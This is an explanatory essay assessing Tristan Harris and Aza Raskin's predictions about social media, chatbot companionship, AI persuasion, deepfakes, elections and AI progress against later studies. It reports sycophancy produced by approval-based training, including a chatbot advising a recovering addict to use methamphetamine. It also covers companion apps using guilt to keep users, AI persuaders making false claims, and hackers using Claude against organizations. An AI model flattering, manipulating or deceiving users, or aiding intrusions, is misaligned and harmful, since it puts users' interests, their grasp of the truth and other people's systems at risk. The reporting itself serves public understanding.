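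The remaining disagreement is over what counts as a small effect. Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below that line. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations, the figure from the review of 32 trials, would lower that share to about 5.0%, a drop of a third. Raising it by 0.05, the figure from the largest experiment, would lower the share only to 7.0%, a drop of about 9%. Among the 39 million American adolescents who use social media, even the smaller drop would mean about 270,000 fewer people below the line. Both calculations assume that everyone benefits equally, that the benefit lasts, and that teenagers respond as adults do.

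Odgers's point about other causes also has some support. In an international comparison of 15-year-olds, life satisfaction differed six times as much between students with a high and a low sense of belonging at school as between those with low and high social media use, according to Commbox's *World Happiness Report 2026*. But this doesn't show what changed after 2012, and heavy social media use might itself weaken a sense of belonging.

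Official bodies have not resolved the dispute. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three American reports from 2023 and 2024 and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped. The Surgeon General wanted further limits on children's access, the National Academies found no basis for saying that social media changes adolescent health across the population, and the American Psychological Association called it neither inherently harmful nor inherently beneficial.

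### Attention spans

Harris told the senators that "the average time we focus drops". That could mean people switch tasks more often, or have become less able to concentrate when they try.

Some evidence suggests that people switch screens more often than they used to. Gloria Mark, who studies people at their computers, found that they stayed on one screen for about two and a half minutes in 2004 and about 47 seconds in more recent studies. The studies mostly followed small groups of office workers, who are interrupted by email and chat as well as social media.

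In 2024 Denise Andrzejewski and colleagues combined results from a standard concentration test that people in 32 countries took between 1990 and 2021. Adults' scores rose, and children's showed no overall change. The test lasts a few minutes, so it can't show whether people still have the patience for a long book. But it is the closest thing to a direct check on Harris's claim about concentration, and the results don't support him.

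Experiments show that nearby phones distract people. A notification disrupts thinking for about seven seconds, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*, and the number of notifications and how often people check their phones predict distraction better than total screen time does. In another experiment, blocking mobile internet for two weeks improved performance on a test of sustained attention, but the block removed much more than social media. Wezel et al. (2021) tried to isolate social media by asking one group to halve its use for a week and another to cut it by 10%, but several people in the 10% group cut back much more than asked, which ruined the comparison.

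No one has run a randomized trial in which some children watch short videos for years and others watch none, and no one is likely to. An improvement after two weeks offline suggests that at least some of the damage is reversible, which fits distraction better than a permanently shortened attention span.

### What the critics knew when they spoke

The addiction claim has the best support of the three, if it means that many people use social media more than they want to and that some design features contribute. Harris had good grounds for it in 2019, because he had worked among people who built such features. But a designer can know that a feature increases use without knowing how many users are addicted or whether the feature makes teenagers depressed.

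Harris made stronger claims about teenagers than the evidence supported. When he testified in June 2019, Orben and Przybylski had already reported a tiny correlation, and an early version of the experiment on leaving Facebook had found a modest benefit. The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges came three years later, and Meta had not yet run Project Mercury. Harris wrote that the pursuit of likes and followers "helped fuel" a mental health crisis, which the later research makes plausible. But elsewhere in the same statement he dropped "helped" and wrote that constant visibility to others had fueled it, and even the later research can't establish that social media was the main cause. He had even less evidence for his claims about attention.

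*The Social Dilemma* repeated the stronger version to a much larger audience. Aiken (2020), a professor of cyberpsychology, asked in a review titled *The Social Diatribe* why the film-makers had not interviewed scientists from the relevant fields. That is a little unfair, since the film includes Haidt and Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist who treats addiction. But both share the film's view, and it left out researchers such as Orben and Przybylski, who had studied the same generation and found only a weak link.

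## Whether chatbots compete for intimacy and can manipulate users

Harris and Raskin recorded "The AI Dilemma" about three months after ChatGPT launched, so researchers have had more than three years to check its predictions about the race for intimacy, chatbots for children and AlphaPersuade, an imagined superhuman persuader. AlphaPersuade would train by playing a game in which each player has a secret topic and tries to make the other say positive things about it. Harris and Raskin called this "completely possible with today's technology" and expected companies to use the result in chatbots that people had grown close to.

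The warning about children was mostly an observation, since Snapchat's chatbot was already out. Replika, which the speakers also mentioned, had offered AI friends since 2017. Their prediction was that the rest of the industry would follow.

### How many people confide in chatbots

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs, or a user adopts, as a friend, partner or confidant. Estimates of how many people have one depend heavily on the question asked. The best-known figure is 72%, the share of 1,060 American teenagers who said they had used a companion in a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about media. *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (Axios, 2025) reports that the survey's definition included ChatGPT when teenagers used it as a companion. Common Sense's head of research told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused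 companions with ordinary chatbots.

A few months later, Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) asked about particular uses and got much lower figures. The table adds results from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), and a survey of British adults in Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025).

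| Who | What they had used AI for | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 13 to 17, spring 2025 | Companionship, broadly defined | 72% | Axios |
| Americans aged 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | Casual conversation | 16% | Pew Research Center |
| The same group | Emotional support or advice | 12% | Pew Research Center |
| Americans aged 9 to 17 who use AI, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% | Common Sense Media |
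| American adults, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 10% | Pew Research Center |
| The same group | Companionship | 4% | Pew Research Center |
| British adults, over the past year | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support | 33% | Kirk and colleagues |

NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a higher figure for children, from a survey that asked an even broader question. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students and found that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That would include the 15-year-old who told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT whether a chemistry test would ruin his grades, a much less intimate use than having an AI girlfriend.

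Most young people don't seem very attached to chatbots. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that only 11% of teenage users enjoy AI "a lot". Among children and teenagers, 4% chose ChatGPT as the platform they couldn't live without, while 32% of teenagers chose YouTube. But a minority do feel close to chatbots. In the March 2026 survey, a quarter of those who had discussed their feelings with AI, or about 8% of all American children aged 9 to 17, said it sometimes understood them better than most people do.

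### What emotional use does to people

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in spring 2025. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Most of the users they sampled talked to ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

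*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Those who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

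Participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more, though press coverage often treats the correlation as an effect of chatbots. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. It does show that design affects use, because people talked to the engaging voice for about 40% longer than they typed to the text version. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, the engaging voice looked slightly better than text for loneliness and dependence, but that adjustment would hide any harm the voice did by keeping people talking.

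Kirk and colleagues tested companionship more directly. They made a model warmer or colder by adding a pattern of numbers, called a "steering vector", to its internal calculations. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to the model at one setting for five to ten minutes every weekday. In the first session, people rated the warm settings 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Even so, people with a warm chatbot were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points keener on AI companionship in future. Their mental health and social lives were no better than those of people with a cold chatbot.

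The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because, over a month, they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This classification is not a diagnosis. Warmth produced one extra case for every 23 people. Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting and fell at the warmest.

Companions can also comfort people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a human peer helped more. These average results don't rule out serious harm to a few vulnerable users, which the lawsuits over young users' deaths allege.

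The most surprising trial studied the use of AI assistants generally rather than companionship. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and its members met more people in person. The effect on loneliness is about as large as the gain in well-being from leaving Facebook for four weeks. The two-week group's mood and general well-being did not detectably change.

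Yet 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Without it, some took their questions to friends or colleagues instead. If the result holds up, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier just by being useful, even if the company behind it isn't competing for intimacy.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It can arise without anyone intending it:

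1. A company collects judgments of its chatbot's answers. Paid raters pick the better of two answers, or users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.
2. Engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments and give every answer a score.
3. They train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

The last step can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose a flattering answer over a frank one 55% of the time. A standard reward model would score the flattering answer higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of flattery by *e* (about 2.72) to the power of 0.2 ÷ β, where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, so a chatbot that flattered half the time before training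 would do so 88% of the time afterward.

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025. It updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days after users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding a decision to stop taking medication. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that limited flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because its measurements and user trials looked good. The *New York Times* later reported that users in those trials had been more likely to come back each day.

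In experiments by Williams and Carroll, a chatbot trained on approval from simulated users told a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. Standard tests for sycophancy often missed such behavior. Using another model to filter out bad training examples sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Chatbots in general also became friendlier. Kirk and colleagues used a model to score 100 others, released from 2023 to 2025, on how much they tried to build a relationship with the user. The average score rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Kirk and colleagues suspect that companies overfit their models to ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing.

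Some companion apps exploit attachment more openly. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how six popular apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or similar tactics. In experiments, such replies increased users' activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. One wellness app used none of these tactics, so companies can evidently avoid them.

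### What the companies are optimizing

In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said it paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Two months later, according to the *New York Times*, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. Return visits are a less harmful target than time spent, since someone can return daily for good reasons, but they are still a proxy objective.

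Advertising strengthens the incentive. When OpenAI announced ads in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not show them near sensitive subjects such as mental health. It also promised not to sell conversations to advertisers or optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Outsiders can check the labels, but they can't see what OpenAI rewards in training. In February, Anthropic promised to keep ads out of Claude.

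Meta went further than OpenAI. In most countries, it has used people's conversations with its AI assistant since December 2025 to choose the ads and posts they see, though it says it excludes subjects such as health, religion and politics. Harris told senators in 2019 that Facebook was like a priest who hears two billion confessions and sells access to the confession booth. The comparison was exaggerated when Facebook mostly had likes and clicks, but it fits much better now that people type their worries into a Meta chatbot.

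### The voodoo doll and Cambridge Analytica

Harris's claim that platforms hold a "voodoo doll" of each user implies that knowing a person well makes them easy to manipulate. The standard example is Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. It obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz that only about 300,000 people had installed, and boasted of having up to 5,000 pieces of information on every American adult.

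Britain's Information Commissioner investigated Cambridge Analytica for more than three years and reported in 2020 that it had mostly used common commercial methods, which some of its own staff doubted worked. The commissioner also found that it had no significant role in the Brexit referendum. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived users, and Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty over its privacy practices. The inquiries found a serious abuse of personal data, but no good evidence that it had changed an election.

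Targeting can work to some extent. Sandra Matz and colleagues showed in 2017 that Facebook ads matched to people's personalities brought in up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. But in the experiment that produced this figure, only 390 of the about 3.1 million people who saw the ads bought anything. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues found that political ads chosen to suit one trait of the viewer were more persuasive on some issues, but that matching more traits brought no further gain, so a detailed profile of a person may be little more useful than a rough one.

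### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of AI persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to win them over to a chosen position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. On average, the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group, which is a lot for a single conversation about politics. For GPT-4o, one of the models, about 40% of the effect remained a month later.

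The researchers also varied what the models knew, how they had trained them and what they told them to do:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI personal information about the user | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Adding a reward model that picks the most persuasive reply, on open models | 2.3 |
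| Using a newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |

Personalization mattered least. The personal information included the participant's starting opinion and reasons and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. A smaller study, with 900 participants, suggests that personalization matters more. Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 beat human opponents in online debates when it knew a few facts about the other person, but not when it knew nothing. The larger study deserves more weight, but neither gave the AI anything like years of private conversations.

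The most persuasive versions made the most checkable claims, and more of those claims were false. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims did not seem to be what made the models persuasive, because telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive. The models apparently kept making claims after they ran out of good evidence.

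### Chatbots against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared chatbots with people who had good reason to try hard. The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
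| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after practicing against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by about 7 pence.

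The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied the coached debaters. Participants were barely better than chance at noticing false claims.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers who agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot for that long.

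### Which of the 2023 predictions came true

Harris and Raskin's AlphaPersuade prediction was specific and early, and they were right about the result, at least in text. When they made it, AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people. By 2026, none of the human persuaders in the attitude experiments, including world champions, had a reliably better record than the AI.

The critics were wrong to expect chatbots to learn persuasion through self-play. Self-play works in Go because the rules determine the winner, but a model that practices persuasion on a copy of itself learns what sways the copy, which may not sway a person. The nearest thing to AlphaPersuade is the reward model from 2025, which learned from more than 56,000 conversations with real people. It made the leading commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive. Ordinary chatbots that were simply told to provide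 information beat the experts.

This also gives little support to the voodoo doll metaphor, because knowledge of the topic helped the AI persuade people far more than knowledge of the person did. Doctorow was right to doubt that personal data gives companies control over minds, but it was a mistake to conclude that machines would not become unusually persuasive.

Harris and Raskin were partly right about the race to intimacy. Chatbots did become warmer, companion apps do exploit attachment, and almost half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. But companies have not competed mainly for intimacy. In an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations cited by Zhao and colleagues, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, far behind practical guidance, information and writing. Much of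 the warmth may also be a side effect of training on approval, which could happen even at a company that isn't seeking intimacy with users.

Nobody has shown that companies can use a trusted companion chatbot to slowly change what a person believes, as Harris and Raskin feared. In the persuasion experiments, people had a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations had little effect on attachment, but the trial lasted only a month and did not measure persuasion. A proper test would compare a companion that someone has used for a year with a new chatbot making the same argument.

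## How the forecasts about elections, fake media and AI progress fared

AlphaPersuade was the most original forecast in "The AI Dilemma", but others were bolder. In the same talk, Harris and Raskin said that people would soon be unable to trust their eyes and ears, that elections were about to stop being human, and that AI had begun to improve AI. Nearly four years later, there is enough evidence to score most of these statements. The table also includes Harris's 2019 remark about deepfakes. The last column shows how loosely each forecast was worded, because vague forecasts deserve less credit when they come true.

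| Statement | What would make it true | Verdict | Room in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All content-based verification breaks this year" (2023) | By the end of 2023, nobody can rely on a voice, a video or a picture of a document | Wrong, though fakes beat some checks | Little |
| "2024 will be the last human election" | After 2024, the side with more computing power wins | No sign of it so far | A great deal |
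| Criminals will use cloned voices, and scams will grow exponentially | Voice cloning becomes a common method and losses multiply | Right about the method, not about the growth | Some, as it has no date or figure |
| AI will bring "automated exploitation of code" | AI finds and exploits flaws in real software with little help | Right | Some, as it has no date |
| AI will reach expert level on tests such as competition mathematics in 2023 | A model matches a top contestant by December 2023 | Right, but about a year early | Little |
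| "AI makes stronger AI", on a double exponential curve | AI does much of the work of building AI, and progress keeps accelerating | Right about the work, unsettled about the curve | A great deal |
| Deepfakes are "checkmate on the limits of the human mind" (2019) | People can't spot fakes and have no other way to find out the truth | Right about spotting them, wrong about the rest | A great deal |

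### Fake voices and fake documents

Content-based verification means judging whether something is genuine by looking at or listening to it. Harris and Raskin imagined a scammer who calls a child, records a few seconds of speech, and then calls the parents in the child's voice to ask for a Social Security number. They said criminals had begun doing this within the past week, so the scenario was partly a report of current events.

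Some checks did fail. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a synthetic copy of his voice to get into his bank account. A year later, his publication 404 Media used a $15 picture of a fake British passport, bought from a website, to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. Around the same time, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid criminals about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants were fakes. But the forecast was that "all" such checks would fail "this year", and banks, courts and newspapers kept using voices, documents and video after 2023.

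Harris later told a story that shows how a convincing fake can still be exposed. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed in The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), he said that a friend's mother had called him in alarm. She had just received a call from what sounded like her daughter, in tears, saying that a kidnapper wanted money. The voice had fooled the mother, but Harris tracked the friend down and found that she was safe.

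Fraud figures don't show the "exponential scams" forecast in the talk. Americans' reported fraud losses rose 42%, from $8.8 billion in 2022 to $12.5 billion in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Losses to impostors, the category that includes fake relatives, rose only 13%, from about $2.6 billion to $2.95 billion. If cloned voices had been driving a surge in fraud, this category should have grown faster than the rest. However, many victims never report a scam, and the commission doesn't count cloned voices separately. Fraudsters also use deepfakes of celebrities to sell bogus investments, which the commission counts in a different category.

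The evidence supports the first half of Harris's "checkmate" remark. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies of whether people can spot deepfakes and found an average accuracy of about 56%, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. In 2025, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

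But "checkmate" overstates the problem, because people who can't spot a fake can still ask who recorded it and whether anyone else saw the same thing. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit. Other photographs, videos and thousands of witnesses showed that the crowd was real. Deepfakes also give politicians an excuse to deny real evidence, as Trump did, and "checkmate" leaves out that harm. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested that excuse in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a real scandal as misinformation won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before the best video generators existed, so video evidence may now be easier to deny.

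### The last human election

The forecast implied that the 2024 elections would still be human, but most people who mock it test it against those elections. Harris and Raskin said that later candidates would be human figureheads and that "whoever has the greater compute power will win". Campaigns would use AI to write messages and test them on the whole population, and bots would build relationships with voters "over the next six years". On that schedule, the persuasion would run until 2029.

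There is little sign that the change had begun by the 2024 elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive anyone. Most of the rest would have been cheap to make without AI, for instance by hiring an impressionist or mislabeling an old video. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI had changed the result of the American presidential election, although they warned that data on voters' behavior was scarce.

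In the best-known case, robocalls with an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told thousands of New Hampshire voters in January 2024 not to vote in the primary. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Regulators fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million and ruled that the law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices.

All these studies concern fakes that somebody noticed. They would miss the influence of a chatbot that befriended a voter over several years, which the persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 make more plausible than it was when Harris and Raskin described it. Even then, computing power wouldn't necessarily decide the winner, because rival campaigns can use much the same models and their efforts would partly cancel out. In the 2025 race for mayor of New York, Zohran Mamdani beat Andrew Cuomo, although Cuomo's supporters had far more money to spend and his campaign published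 AI-generated attack ads. That is only one race, but the forecast was that the side with more computing power "will win", not that it usually would. The first presidential election that can test the forecast is in 2028, and even then people will disagree about what makes an election human.

### Mathematics, hacking and AI that builds AI

Harris and Raskin based their forecast about mathematics on a prize competition. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted that AI would solve 52% of a set of competition problems four years later. A Google model passed 50% within about a year. Harris and Raskin concluded that AI would probably reach expert level on tests of this kind during 2023.

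In a small trial by the test's creators, a doctoral student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. By the end of 2023 the best published result was about 84%, from a version of GPT-4 that could run code to check its answers. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% in September 2024. The date given in the talk was therefore about nine months too early, while the forecasters' date for reaching 50% was roughly three years too late.

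AI has since gone far beyond competition problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Harris and Raskin were clearly right that AI would be able to hack computer systems. In a small demonstration during the talk, one of the speakers gave GPT-3 some code from an email server, asked it to find a flaw, and got a working program to exploit it. In November 2025 Harris told Bartlett that models had found 15 previously unexploited flaws in open-source software over the summer. That month Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations, with the AI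 doing 80% to 90% of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. In October 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), researchers at the startup Cathedral said their agents had taken less than 12 hours to get into some of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the researchers had overstated the risk.

The talk's claim that "AI makes stronger AI" was already true in a modest way, since developers were using models to generate training data and transcribe audio. As an example, the speakers said that AI could make 25% of code two and a half times faster, but the study they seem to have meant used short practice programs, not the software that trains AI.

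The second part was that progress would follow a double exponential. A quantity that doubles every year might go 2, 4, 8, 16, while one on a double exponential might go 2, 4, 16, 256, because its growth rate keeps rising. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

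An outside test in October gave the forecast less support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Epoch's index of overall capability had been rising steadily, by about 14 points a year, until Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend in November. That could be the start of an acceleration, but one model is too little evidence to establish a double exponential.

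### Half of AI researchers

The talk was reporting other people's forecasts when it claimed that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from a failure to control AI. The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied.

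Random subsets of the survey's respondents answered one of two questions about the probability of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the question about future AI advances in general and 10% for the one about human inability to control AI. Only 162 people answered the second question, as Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed out in Techdirt, and the "half of AI researchers" are the 81 of them who gave 10% or more.

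Harris and Raskin quoted the question that drew the higher answers. They also left out "disempowerment", which includes futures where people survive but no longer run the world. Their comparison with an airplane is also misleading. Passengers want to know about the plane they are boarding, but the survey asked about future systems and set no date. Most people who publish at conferences also don't build the leading models.

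The 83% of researchers who did not reply could distort the result much more than the small sample size of 162. If the 162 were a random sample of all the researchers contacted, the true share giving at least 10% would probably lie between 42% and 58%. In the extreme case where all the non-respondents would have given less than 10%, the true share would be only about 9%. Answers to such questions also vary widely with the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who attended a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% beforehand to a similar question.

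AI Impacts has a fairly good reply in its *FAQ*, where Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains that the invitation did not mention risk. In the 2023 survey, people who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. If worried researchers had been more likely to respond, those who had thought little about the subject should have given lower answers.

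The larger 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers also broadly supports the talk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. "Half" is near the top of that range, but Harris and Raskin were right that a large share of the field took the danger seriously.

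The estimates may still be inaccurate. In 2022 the median answer was higher for the more specific question, although AI can't be more likely to cause a disaster in one particular way than to cause it at all. AI Impacts suggests this may be chance, or that a more detailed story sounds more likely. Between the two surveys, the researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Grace herself sees little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable.

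Other groups gave much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, put it at 0.38%. The question set a deadline and excluded disempowerment, which explains some of the difference from the higher figures, but hardly all of it.

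### The job forecast and other open predictions

The best-known forecast attributed to Harris in 2026 may not be his. *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026), a Fortune article about the Bartlett interview, attributes the warning to him in its headline, but the text gives 2027 as the earliest year in which industry leaders expect artificial general intelligence. Harris had told Bartlett that the industry's range was two to ten years and that it was not clear how long it would take. When Bartlett asked whether there would be immense job losses, Harris answered "Absolutely" but named no year. The headline may have come from the podcast's description on listen.style, which mentions a "global collapse by 2027".

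Suppose a collapse means 10% unemployment, a level the United States reached in 2009 and passed in 2020. HRD America reported a rate of 4.0% for November 2026, so about ten million more Americans would have to lose their jobs. That would have to happen within a few weeks if "by 2027" means the start of the year, or within a little over a year if it means the end. The labor market is unhealthy, since payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, but it is far from collapse.

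Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in a typical month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not disclose that AI led to others, so the true number could be lower or higher.

Harris has better evidence on young workers. He cited research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who used payroll records and found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to that of workers in less exposed jobs. Harris called this a "13% job loss", which leaves out the comparison, but he was right that the early signs were among people starting their careers. Firms can reduce employment in this group without announcing layoffs if they stop hiring graduates.

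People at Anthropic disagree about how AI will affect jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, who saw no significant effect on the American labor market by July 2026. In November, a safeguards researcher at the company predicted superhuman AI by the end of 2027 and permanent unemployment for almost everyone, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become* (2026). Amodei's forecast is the easiest of these to score because it has both a number and a deadline, which is not true of anything Harris said to Bartlett about jobs.

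His more recent warnings are even vaguer. In September 2026 he said that humanity was halfway to losing control of AI, and agreed that AI getting into nuclear weapons systems was a real concern, according to TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Warns Humanity Is Halfway to Full Takeover* (2026). The "halfway" claim can't be checked without a way to measure how close humanity is to losing control.

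### Capabilities and consequences

Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress rather than expecting too much too soon. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, yet he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September. The superforecasters' poor results on AI progress are also a reason not to take much comfort from their 0.38% estimate.

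Harris and Raskin, like the company leaders, expected results in mathematics somewhat too early. This is not surprising, because they had prepared the talk by interviewing people in the industry. Their other claims about AI's abilities, including hacking, copying voices and persuading people, also held up well. This is a good record for 2023, when many people still dismissed chatbots as toys, but several of these successes reflect the same general improvement in AI, so they are not fully independent.

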